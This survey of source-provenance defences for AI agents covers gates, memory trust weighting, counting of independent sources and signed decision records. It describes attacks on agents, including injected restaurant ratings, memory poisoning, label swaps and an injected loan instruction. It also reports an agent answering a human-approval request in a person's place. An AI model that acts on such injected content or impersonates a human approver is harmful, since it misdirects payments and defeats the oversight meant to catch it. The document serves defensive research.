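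In the paper's headline result, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3 percent of successful attacks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn and allowed 95.1 percent of harmless runs. That version had learned its rules and allowlist from the same runs used to test it. Sequeira and colleagues defend this as a fair comparison with rivals whose policies are written in advance for the whole benchmark, but the result does not predict performance on new tasks. When they held back a fifth of the runs for testing each time, the same rule-based version blocked 93.2 percent of attacks and allowed 87.1 percent of harmless runs. A version with a machine-learning classifier blocked 91.2 percent of attacks and allowed 69.1 percent of harmless runs, partly because it had few examples to learn from. The classifier version reached 96.8 and 96.4 percent on a larger dataset that the researchers generated themselves.

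Agent-Sentry would not protect the treasury from a label swap. It classifies each data-reading tool as a whole as either trusted or untrusted, so the ledger balance and the forecast would get the same classification. It also assumes that data reaches the agent unaltered.

### Sources without standing to make a claim

One objection to all this work on labels is that a source can be correctly identified and still lack the authority to make a particular statement. For example, a supplier's authenticated email might state that the company's finance director has approved a payment. The "supplier" label and the signature are both correct, but the supplier's statement is not evidence that the director approved the payment.

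Ma and colleagues distinguish integrity (nobody has forged the source) from authorization (the user chose to rely on it). In their example, a signed advertisement has perfect integrity, but the user never asked for it. Letting the user name the permitted sources in the request partly answers this objection. But ROPE keeps one list of named sources for the whole task, so if the user names Lily as the source of a document link, a value from Lily's email can also fill any other argument whose rule accepts named sources.

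*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) responds more directly by limiting the claims that may be made in each field of a tool result. In its example, a user asks for noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. Honest Bowl is rated 4.5 and Attacker Noodles 3.9, but the owner of Attacker Noodles writes in the restaurant's descriptive tags that the restaurant's platform rating is now 4.9. The agent orders from Attacker Noodles. A guard reviewing the order approves it because, based on the agent's information, it matches the user's request.

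Kariyappa and colleagues use the term "provenance overreach" for a source supplying content that it has no authority to set. A merchant may describe its food but may not set the platform's ratings, so a tag that changes its rating is a violation even if the new rating is true. Before the agent reads a tool result, PIPES has a language model check that each open text field contains the kind of content it normally holds and does not contradict a more trusted source. Emails and webpages can contain almost anything, so PIPES uses the agent's earlier steps to work out what to expect. For instance, if the agent opened an inbox to find a GitHub login code, PIPES expects a code from GitHub.

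The researchers tested 195 attacks, each of which controlled one part of a tool result. An attacking model had ten attempts and, after each failure, saw the reasoning of the agent and the defence. Across six groups of tasks, average attack success fell from 84.7 to 2.3 percent with Gemma 4 31B as the agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, which resisted most attacks without a defence, it fell from 21.6 to 1.1 percent. The guard that reviewed actions did much worse on the tasks with restaurants, shops and travel, where 29 to 50 percent of attacks on Gemma still succeeded. Gemma was also the attacker and the model behind every defence, so a stronger attacker might find more gaps.

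PIPES takes its labels from descriptions of each field, including who controls it and what it may contain. Tool developers could publish these descriptions, but few do, so the researchers wrote their own from documentation and up to ten sample values per field. A wrong description gives a source too much or too little authority. For emails, PIPES relies on the sender that the mail application has authenticated. The researchers did not test what happens if an attacker falsifies such evidence of a source.

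The treasury swap would pass PIPES's checks. PIPES checks the format of numbers and of fields with a fixed list of permitted values, then treats them as trusted facts and judges other text against them. The balance is a number, and "bank ledger" is a permitted value. After the swap, PIPES could even reject a truthful comment that identified 4.2 million as the forecast, because the comment would contradict the "trusted" source field.

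Standing also doesn't guarantee truth. A merchant that lies about its own ingredients stays within its role, so PIPES lets the lie pass. Conversely, a source without standing is sometimes right. A supplier's email may be the first sign of an error in the ledger, and a system that deletes the email loses the warning. Kariyappa and colleagues removed violating text in their tests, but a company could instead mark it and let the agent investigate. Either way, the company has to decide who may assert what, because a signature doesn't establish that.

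### Hard limits and soft weights

In the gates described so far, one failed check blocks a call or removes a field. A softer approach lets untrusted information in but gives it less weight. This has worked badly in agent memory.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested soft weighting in Aegis, a memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. The attack added plain false statements, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. They made up 1.2 percent of the memory and contained no commands, and a filter that screens new memories rejected none of the 360. The defence therefore depended on how Aegis ranks memories when the agent looks something up:

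score = *w*ₛ × similarity to the question + *w*ₜ × trust + smaller terms.

Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. Ignoring smaller terms, a false memory outranks a genuine one when its similarity advantage is greater than 0.7*w*ₜ/*w*ₛ. With Aegis's original weights (*w*ₜ = 0.15 and *w*ₛ = 0.60), this threshold is 0.175. The false memories repeated the wording of the questions and had an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had almost no effect. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raises the threshold to 0.544.

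| What the memory contained | Correct answers, no trust weighting | Shipped weights | Higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine conversations only | 85.0% | | |
| Added false statements | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| Added false statements, with much harmless material also marked untrusted | 31.7% | | 70.0% |
| No false statements, but the evidence for each answer marked untrusted | 85.8% | | 4.2% |

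The last row shows the drawback of the higher weight, which removed the true answer from the results for all 120 questions when that answer came from an untrusted source. (The 70.0 percent in the row above makes the weighting look better than it is, because the weighting also removed irrelevant material.) The higher weight also removed honest content more thoroughly than the attacker's. In the first attack test, false statements still made up 8.8 percent of what the agent retrieved, probably because their author had written them to match the questions.

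Karunanidhi concludes that no weight in a formula of this kind would work, but the experiments covered only two settings, and the rest of the support is reasoning from the formula. The proposed alternative, which nobody has tested yet, is a quota on how much of the retrieved material may be untrusted. A quota would at least leave room for the only available evidence, whatever its source.

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, combines a soft method with a hard cap. The memory stores a probability for each possible fact and adjusts it with every new claim. Each claim has a reliability

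*r* = min(reliability of the source, confidence of the wording).

Confident wording can therefore never raise a claim's reliability rating above the limit for its source. This limit is necessary because wording is easy to manipulate. A model that rated claims by their wording gave an average reliability of 0.96 to false claims phrased like "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified".

If a fact has two possible values, each claim multiplies the odds of the value it supports by *r*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the source's reliability rating. For a source rated 0.2 that factor is 0.25, so each repetition of a false claim lowers the probability that the memory assigns to it. At 0.5 a claim has no effect, and above 0.5 an attacker can get a false value accepted by repeating it enough times. This is consistent with Singh's simulation, in which fifty false claims from a source rated 0.2 never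 overturned four trusted ones, but the defence failed for sources rated above about 0.55.

The same arithmetic works against honest sources with low ratings. A true correction from a source rated 0.3 multiplies the odds of the truth by 0.43, so the memory treats the correction as evidence that the claim it makes is false. When Singh sent true corrections through such a source, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent on average. The tests were synthetic and assumed that every source already had the right rating. When the false claims passed through a trusted tool, they took on its rating and the attack succeeded every time, unless they kept the rating of their original source.

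For an irreversible payment, a hard limit is better than a soft weight, because a soft weight lets enough similarity or repetition make up for the wrong source, and an attacker can often supply both. In memory search, wrongly excluding material can do as much damage as wrongly including it, so there is more reason to keep untrusted material available and apply the hard limit later, when the agent tries to act on it.

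### Agreement among records with one origin

Repeating a false claim is an effective attack on many systems because they count records instead of sources. In Singh's simulation, a memory that followed the majority rejected the false claims when there were three against four true ones, but accepted them when there were ten. Karunanidhi's attack wrote three versions of each false statement, which filled three of the 15 places in the agent's search results. In both cases the extra records contained no new evidence.

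Suppose each source is wrong 10 percent of the time. If three independent sources report the same balance, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If the three records are copies from one source, the chance is one in ten. An agent that treats the copies as independent underestimates the chance of error by a factor of 100.

Even without an attacker, this can easily happen in a treasury. A dashboard, a weekly report and a spreadsheet may all show 4.2 million because all three take the figure from the cash forecast. They have different names and formats and may be on different servers, so they look like three confirmations of the balance. A gate that requires two sources would approve the payment.

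To prevent this, the gate has to trace each record back to its first source, group the records that share one, and count the groups. PACT's tags contain the necessary information because merging never deletes an origin, but PACT doesn't use it for counting. Two records would count as independent only if they shared no origins. For example, a report that combines the ledger with the forecast could not confirm the forecast, because both would list the forecast as an origin. Louck's requirement of two independent trusted sources is ineffective without a test of this kind.

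Grouping records by origin works only if the labels are correct. An attacker who can label two copies of a record with different origins can make one source count as two. Records of unknown origin should share a single group, because otherwise an attacker could gain votes by deleting labels. The labels also have to go back far enough to reveal shared sources. Two data vendors may buy their prices from the same exchange feed, and a gate that checks only the vendors' names will count them as two sources.

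### Blocked work and delay

A gate that checks sources refuses some legitimate actions because a correct value came from an untrusted source. In one ROPE test with no attacker, the user asked the agent to visit an electricity company's website and pay the bill. The account number appeared only in the bill, which ROPE treats as text that anyone might have written, so ROPE refused the payment. It could not tell a real account number from one that an attacker had put there.

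Ma and colleagues counted such cases in runs without attacks, where agents protected by ROPE failed 215 of 411 tasks. Most of these failures had other causes, but in 96 of them ROPE had refused at least one call. In 83 of the 96, the legitimate value came only from text that an attacker could have written. Another ten mostly involved differences in wording, such as an event title that the agent had rephrased, and in the other three the router had chosen too strict a rule.

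Other gates also reduce what agents get done. With PACT, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.4 percent of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 59.8 percent without a defence and 30.9 percent with CaMeL. CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks in Ma and colleagues' tests. PIPES is the exception. Average task scores rose slightly with it, from 90.6 to 92.5 percent for Gemma, but some of the groups had only 20 tasks, so the rise may be due to chance.

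Comparing labels with rules takes almost no time. PACT finished 99 percent of its checks in under 272 microseconds. The delay comes from the language models that some designs use to plan, isolate data or judge unclear cases. Sequeira and colleagues measured the average time for a complete run:

| Defence | Time per run |
|---|---|
| Progent | 4.26 seconds |
| Agent-Sentry, machine-learning version | 4.30 seconds |
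| Agent-Sentry, rule-based version | 5.46 seconds |
| CaMeL | 26.60 seconds |

On the researchers' own dataset, the machine-learning version of Agent-Sentry kept the delay small by sending only 3.1 percent of decisions to its judge. The rule-based version sent 31 percent. ROPE calls a model once per task to set the rules, and PIPES calls one for each tool result it screens.

A company can still complete some blocked tasks by sending refused actions to a person for approval, as Kariyappa and colleagues suggest for violations that PIPES detects. The approval request would need to show the reason for the refusal. For the electricity bill, it could state that the account number appears only in the bill and in none of the user's past payments. The user could then compare the number with an older bill or call the electricity company before approving the payment.

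## Recording which sources a decision relied on

An auditor may ask about the payment months after the gate decided on it. By then the agent's session is over and the ledger balance has changed many times, so the company can answer only from what it stored. A log of the agent's calls leaves out much of what the auditor wants to know.

### What a log of calls leaves out

A log of the original treasury payment might record that the agent asked for balances, the server returned two records, and the agent paid 4.0 million. Unless the log also includes the server's full response, nobody can reconstruct which figures and labels the model read. Even with the full response, the log would show both 3.1 million and 4.2 million but not which one the agent treated as the balance. The auditor could see that the payment broke the rule, but not whether the agent misread a label or ignored the rule.

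Ordinary logs are also easy to change. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) surveyed the documentation of eleven agent-tracing tools and found none that protects its stored traces cryptographically. An administrator could edit an entry without leaving evidence.

A log can also miss a payment if the program pays first and crashes before writing the entry. Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, adds that an injected prompt may have taken over the process that writes the log, so the log is least reliable after such an attack, when the company most needs it.

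### A decision record for the treasury payment

Suppose that by Thursday incoming money has raised the ledger balance to 4.5 million, and that the treasurer must approve any payment above 2 million. The agent proposes the 4.0 million payment again. Before the payment goes out, the runtime writes a decision record.

| Part of the record | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Balance used | Hash of "4.5 million, bank ledger, Thursday 09:58" |
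| Other inputs read | Hash of "4.2 million, cash forecast, Thursday 09:58" |
| Rule | Payment rule, version 7 |
| Action | Pay 4.0 million to the supplier's account |
| Approval | Treasurer's signature over the action and the balance used |
| Verdict | Allow |
| Previous record | Hash of the decision record before this one |

The runtime first checks the cryptographic tag on each input and then computes

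*h* = H(enc(*v*, *s*, *τ*, salt)),

where *v*, *s* and *τ* are the value, label and time of reading as before, and the salt is a random number stored with the input. Without the salt, someone who saw only the hash might recover the balance by trial and error, because there are only five billion amounts in cents below 50 million. Decision record number *n* then gets its own hash,

*d*ₙ = H(enc(inputs, rule, action, approval, verdict, *d*ₙ₋₁)),

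which the runtime signs. The company must keep the inputs as well, because a hash can confirm a stored record but can't reproduce a lost one.

If an employee later relabels the stored forecast as a ledger balance, the forecast no longer matches its hash. Writing a new hash into the decision record invalidates the signature, and deleting the whole record breaks the link from the next one. No later record links to the latest one, so someone outside the company's control has to hold a copy of the latest hash to reveal its deletion. Arslan's tests initially missed this gap. They caught every removal from the middle of a signed log, but a log cut short at the end still passed.

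### Tying a claim to its source and its run

Keeping citations next to a log is not enough to show that both belong to the same decision. A genuine citation of Monday's ledger record could end up beside a genuine log of Wednesday's calls, and checking each separately would not reveal the mismatch.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, propose a receipt that joins them. It starts from a claim in the agent's output, such as "the ledger balance is 4.5 million", and gives the claim's exact position, down to the first and last character. It also gives the location, hash and exact wording of each cited passage. A joint hash covers all of it:

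*D* = H(run, claim, position, cited passages, source versions),

where "run" is itself a hash of the ordered list of events up to the answer. Moving the receipt to another claim or another run changes one of these items, so the hash no longer matches.

The researchers made 1,280 substitutions, 128 of each of ten kinds, and the verifier detected 1,275. When someone moved a claim, receipts exposed the change 99.2 percent of the time. Citations with a separate log, a simpler form of record, exposed it 18.0 percent of the time, or 22.7 percent when both carried the same run number.

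Hu and colleagues also removed the receipt's seven properties one at a time and repeated the attack that each one targets.

| Property | What the verifier checks | Detected with the check | Detected without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The claim is at the stated place in the output | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| Source | The cited passage matches its hash and quotation | 100% | 3.9% |
| Order | The events are complete and in their original order | 100% | 2.3% |
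| Separate scoring | The agent had no access to the answers used for grading | 100% | 1.6% |
| Stored record | The saved files still pass when reloaded | 99.2% | 4.7% |
| Rerun | Running the agent again gives the same events | 98.4% | 6.3% |
| Version and access | The source's version and the agent's permission match | 100% | 2.3% |

Removing one check left detection of the other attacks unchanged, so none of the seven is redundant. But the researchers chose each attack to match a check, and an attacker would not choose attacks that way. The researchers also don't explain how five substitutions got past a comparison of exact hashes.

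A valid receipt is weak evidence that the source supports the claim. On 384 pairs of claims and passages that human annotators had judged, accepting every valid receipt would have let through 93.8 percent of the unsupported claims. A simple filter that compared numbers, names, dates and contradictory words let through 7.3 percent, but it also rejected 14.6 percent of the supported claims.

The design also assumes that the software recording the run can be trusted. Outsiders can check few of the results so far, because the released package replays only one case with two events.

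### Writing the evidence before the payment

Hu and colleagues' receipt comes after the answer, whereas Arslan's system, Janus, writes its record before the action. Janus puts the proposal, the gate's verdict and any approval into a signed, hash-linked log, and the payment cannot proceed until these are safely stored. The gate uses only what the log contains, so an auditor with a copy of the log and one public key can recompute every verdict without running the model.

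This arrangement suits the treasury rule. When a rule compares a payment with a balance, Janus uses the balance that an earlier step published in the log, and the step that pays cannot supply its own. Janus would still accept a forecast that the earlier step had published as the balance.

Arslan tested the ordering by killing the software at every stage of a set of scenarios, 225 times in all. The software always resumed and reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted run.

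Janus enforces the order more strictly for MCP tools than for programs that use its Python library. A proxy holds each MCP call until the record is in storage and the verdict allows the call. A program that uses the library makes the payment itself after the verdict, so nothing would stop it from paying despite a refusal.

### An approval that moved to another amount

Janus had passed every check its own build defined when Arslan, while designing a later experiment, found that it would accept this sequence:

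| Log entry | Amount, in minor units such as cents |
|---|---|
| The gate asks for a person's approval | 100 |
| The person approves, with the reason "ok for 100" | |
| The gate allows the payment | 1,000,000 |
| The agent prepares the payment | 1,000,000 |

Janus had tied the approval to an attempt number, which identifies one try at a step, and the agent could change the amount while that number stayed the same. The audit missed this because it recomputed each verdict from the facts recorded with it. An approval existed for the attempt, and the final entry recorded 1,000,000, so the verdict looked correct. Only comparing entries could reveal that the person had seen a different amount.

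The repair locks the proposal when the gate requests approval. Janus rejects any later verdict on that attempt that concerns different facts, even after a restart, and the audit flags older logs in which the facts changed this way. A second change closed five ways around the repair. Arslan found four of them by rereading the code, and a review found the fifth, in which an answer entered the log before the question had been asked.

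An outside reviewer then had an agent answer a question meant for a person, using the agent's own name and key. Janus accepted this answer too, because it checked the role stated in the answer but not whether a person had given it. A third change fixed this.

For the treasury, the approval should therefore cover the action and the balance record, as in the table above. Even then, the approval doesn't establish what the treasurer saw. In Janus, the device that a person uses to confirm an approval does not display the amount.

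### Loans above the limit

Arslan's experiment compared an agent running under Janus with a plain agent that received the same recorded model outputs. The open-weight model Gemma 4 31B read 50 invented loan applications and recommended whether to approve each one. The lender's limit was €5,000. Twelve applications openly exceeded it, ten contained injected instructions, and the rest were ordinary or malformed.

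| Where the limit was stated | Loans above the limit that the model approved | Plain agent paid | Agent under Janus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only in Janus's policy, currency unit missing from the prompt | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only in Janus's policy, currency unit stated | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In a harsher test, Arslan replaced the model's recommendation with one that approved every application. The test reused the applications as the model had extracted them in the first two conditions. The plain agent paid 20 loans with stated amounts above the limit in one set and 21 in the other, while the agent under Janus paid none.

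These zeros came from a short fixed rule that refused the loans, and Arslan points out that a plain agent with the same rule would also have paid none. When the limit was in the prompt, the model kept to it without the rule. Janus added a signed record of the model's reasons, the amount and the refusal, which an auditor could check later.

In the harsher test, the agent under Janus also paid loans whose stated amounts the application text did not support, four in one run and three in the other. In one case, an injected instruction made the model extract €4,000 from a request for €40,000. Janus evaluated the €4,000 figure, recorded it accurately and paid that amount. Its record linked the payment to the model's extraction, but nothing checked the extraction against the application.

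### Portable records and a draft standard

NovaFabric, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's proposed system, packages a whole agent run in a sealed file that an auditor should be able to check with standard tools. It can also certify that the company removed secrets, such as passwords, before sharing the file. In tests, it rejected all three kinds of tampering tried. It could replay runs using stored model answers, but it did not substitute stored tool results, so only two of ten workloads that used tools finished. That is a serious gap for a record of sources. The files captured on average 65 percent of the kinds of evidence each scenario called for. No independent party has yet tried the verification, and whoever holds the key can seal a false file, as with any signature.

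*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026), an IETF draft, deals more directly with where an agent's beliefs came from. It aims to show in one record whether an action was permitted, what the agent did, and why it believed it should act. It builds on another draft, which defines a signed record of an agent's action, including actions that a gate blocked. Rampalli adds a reference to the authorization and a hash of the agent's memory at the time. The record can also include a statement that the decision used no quarantined memories, which are memories that did not come from the user's own intent and that the system has set apart.

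A verifier can check that last statement only with access to the memory's history, and must otherwise rely on whoever produced the record. Rampalli states that including a reference does not prove it valid, and that protection against tampering does not make the recording software honest. Like Louck's memory monitor, the draft may treat a ledger balance and a forecast alike.

The IETF's document site lists Rampalli's draft as an Internet-Draft, version 00, with informational status. It is dated 5 July 2026 and expires on 6 January 2027. Like Bondar's draft on signed tool results, it is a work in progress and not a standard.

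### Record-keeping duties in EU law

European rules already touch on parts of such a record. Arslan cites three of them:

- **AI Act, Article 12(1).** High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. For systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, the duty applies from 2 December 2027, under an amendment of July 2026.
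- **Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, Article 12.** Financial firms must protect their logs "against tampering, deletion, and unauthorised access". The European Commission adopted this regulation in March 2024 to supplement the EU's law on digital resilience in finance.
- **Delegated Regulation 2018/389, Article 5.** If the amount or payee of a payment changes after the payer has authenticated it, the authentication code must become invalid. The Commission adopted this regulation in November 2017.

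The creditworthiness category would cover an agent like the one in Arslan's loan experiment if a real lender used it. It would not cover a treasury agent that pays suppliers, although the financial rules might still apply to the company or its bank. Janus's first approval mechanism violated the principle that the 2018 regulation sets out for payments.

None of the quoted provisions requires a company to record which source justified a decision. An auditor could have a complete, tamper-resistant log and still be unable to tell whether the agent relied on the ledger or the forecast. Seyedkazemi Ardebili claims only that NovaFabric's files may support a finding of compliance, which qualified people would have to make.

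### When the record preserves a wrong input

If the treasury server mislabels the forecast, even a perfect decision record will contain the hash of "4.2 million, bank ledger", with a valid signature. The company might then trust the payment more than it would have without a record. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to provenance records in general, because a complete record preserves wrong values as accurately as right ones.

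The evidence comes from faulty graphics processors that produced slightly wrong numbers without reporting an error. An agent received predictions of whether 2,009 chemical compounds would block a channel in the heart, which is a safety risk for drugs. It had to choose 402 compounds to measure and decide which of the 2,009 could skip a further test. Wrong predictions changed its decision in 39 of 102 requests.

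In the fault class that changed most decisions, the agent was not to blame, because it still followed the rule it had been given in every run whose inputs changed a decision. The problem was also not visible in the overall result, because the list of 402 always contained 351 compounds labelled as blockers, even though some of the compounds differed.

Checks on the stored data would not have helped either. In an earlier series, these checks flagged none of 16 faulty sets of predictions, because the data had not changed after storage. Checks on the arithmetic flagged all 16. For the treasury, the equivalent of checking the arithmetic is to query the bank again, which has to happen before the payment.

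The record becomes useful once someone has found the error. Yi and colleagues tried two repairs after the agent had read the wrong predictions. Replacing the prediction file corrected none of the 39 decisions, because the agent still had the old values in its conversation. Restoring the agent to a state saved before it read the file, then giving it verified predictions, corrected all 39. Likewise, if a treasury corrects a label in its database, the agent may keep using the old one, so the treasury should save enough of the agent's state to return it to an earlier point.

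A record that links inputs to decisions can also help the company find other payments that relied on the mislabelled forecast. NovaFabric supports such searches, and 99 percent of them took 45.5 milliseconds or less on a graph with 10 million links.

The faults in Yi and colleagues' study were accidents, so the results don't show how well the arithmetic checks would withstand an attacker.

### Sources listed and sources that mattered

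A decision record can list every input the model read and the input the rule required, but that list can't show which inputs influenced the model. A signed list of the agent's own reasons would only establish what the agent claimed.

Another experiment by Yi and colleagues shows that a model can reach a correct conclusion while citing text that doesn't support it. Two small models judged scientific claims after searching a collection of abstracts. The researchers ran each model with correct search scores and with scores from a faulty processor, keeping everything else the same. One claim was that reactive oxygen molecules activate a particular protein when neurons die. Gemma 3 4B correctly judged this claim supported both times, but neither sentence it cited supported the claim. With the correct scores, it cited a sentence about how cells recycle their parts, and with the faulty scores, it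 cited one about how cells sense the size of microbes.

These changes in citations were repeatable in seven combinations of claim and faulty scores, and restoring the correct scores brought back the original citations each time. But these combinations involved only two claims, and the researchers had selected cases in which the faulty scores changed the search results. In a test without that selection, citations differed in 5 of 382 comparisons between faulty and correct scores, and in 8 of 382 comparisons between two runs with the same correct scores.

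A test of influence therefore has to allow for ordinary variation between runs. Yi and colleagues use

*δ* = *D*(A, B) − ½(*D*(A, A) + *D*(B, B)),

where *D*(A, B) is the share of pairs that differ when one run uses input A and the other uses input B, and the other two terms measure the differences between runs with the same input. Suppose a treasury agent pays in 5 percent of runs with true labels (A) and 90 percent with swapped labels (B). Then *D*(A, B) is 0.86, *D*(A, A) is 0.095 and *D*(B, B) is 0.18, so *δ* is about 0.72. The labels clearly influenced the decision. A *δ* near zero would mean that swapping them made little difference, even if the agent cited the ledger every time.

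A company could run this test after a disputed payment if it had kept the inputs and could still use the same model. The result would describe how the agent tends to behave with those inputs, not what happened inside the model at the time.

The gate's verdict is easier to account for because it is a fixed calculation from recorded inputs. An auditor can replace the ledger record with the forecast, recompute the verdict and see exactly what difference the source made, so the company can show why it allowed the payment even if nobody can establish why the model proposed it.
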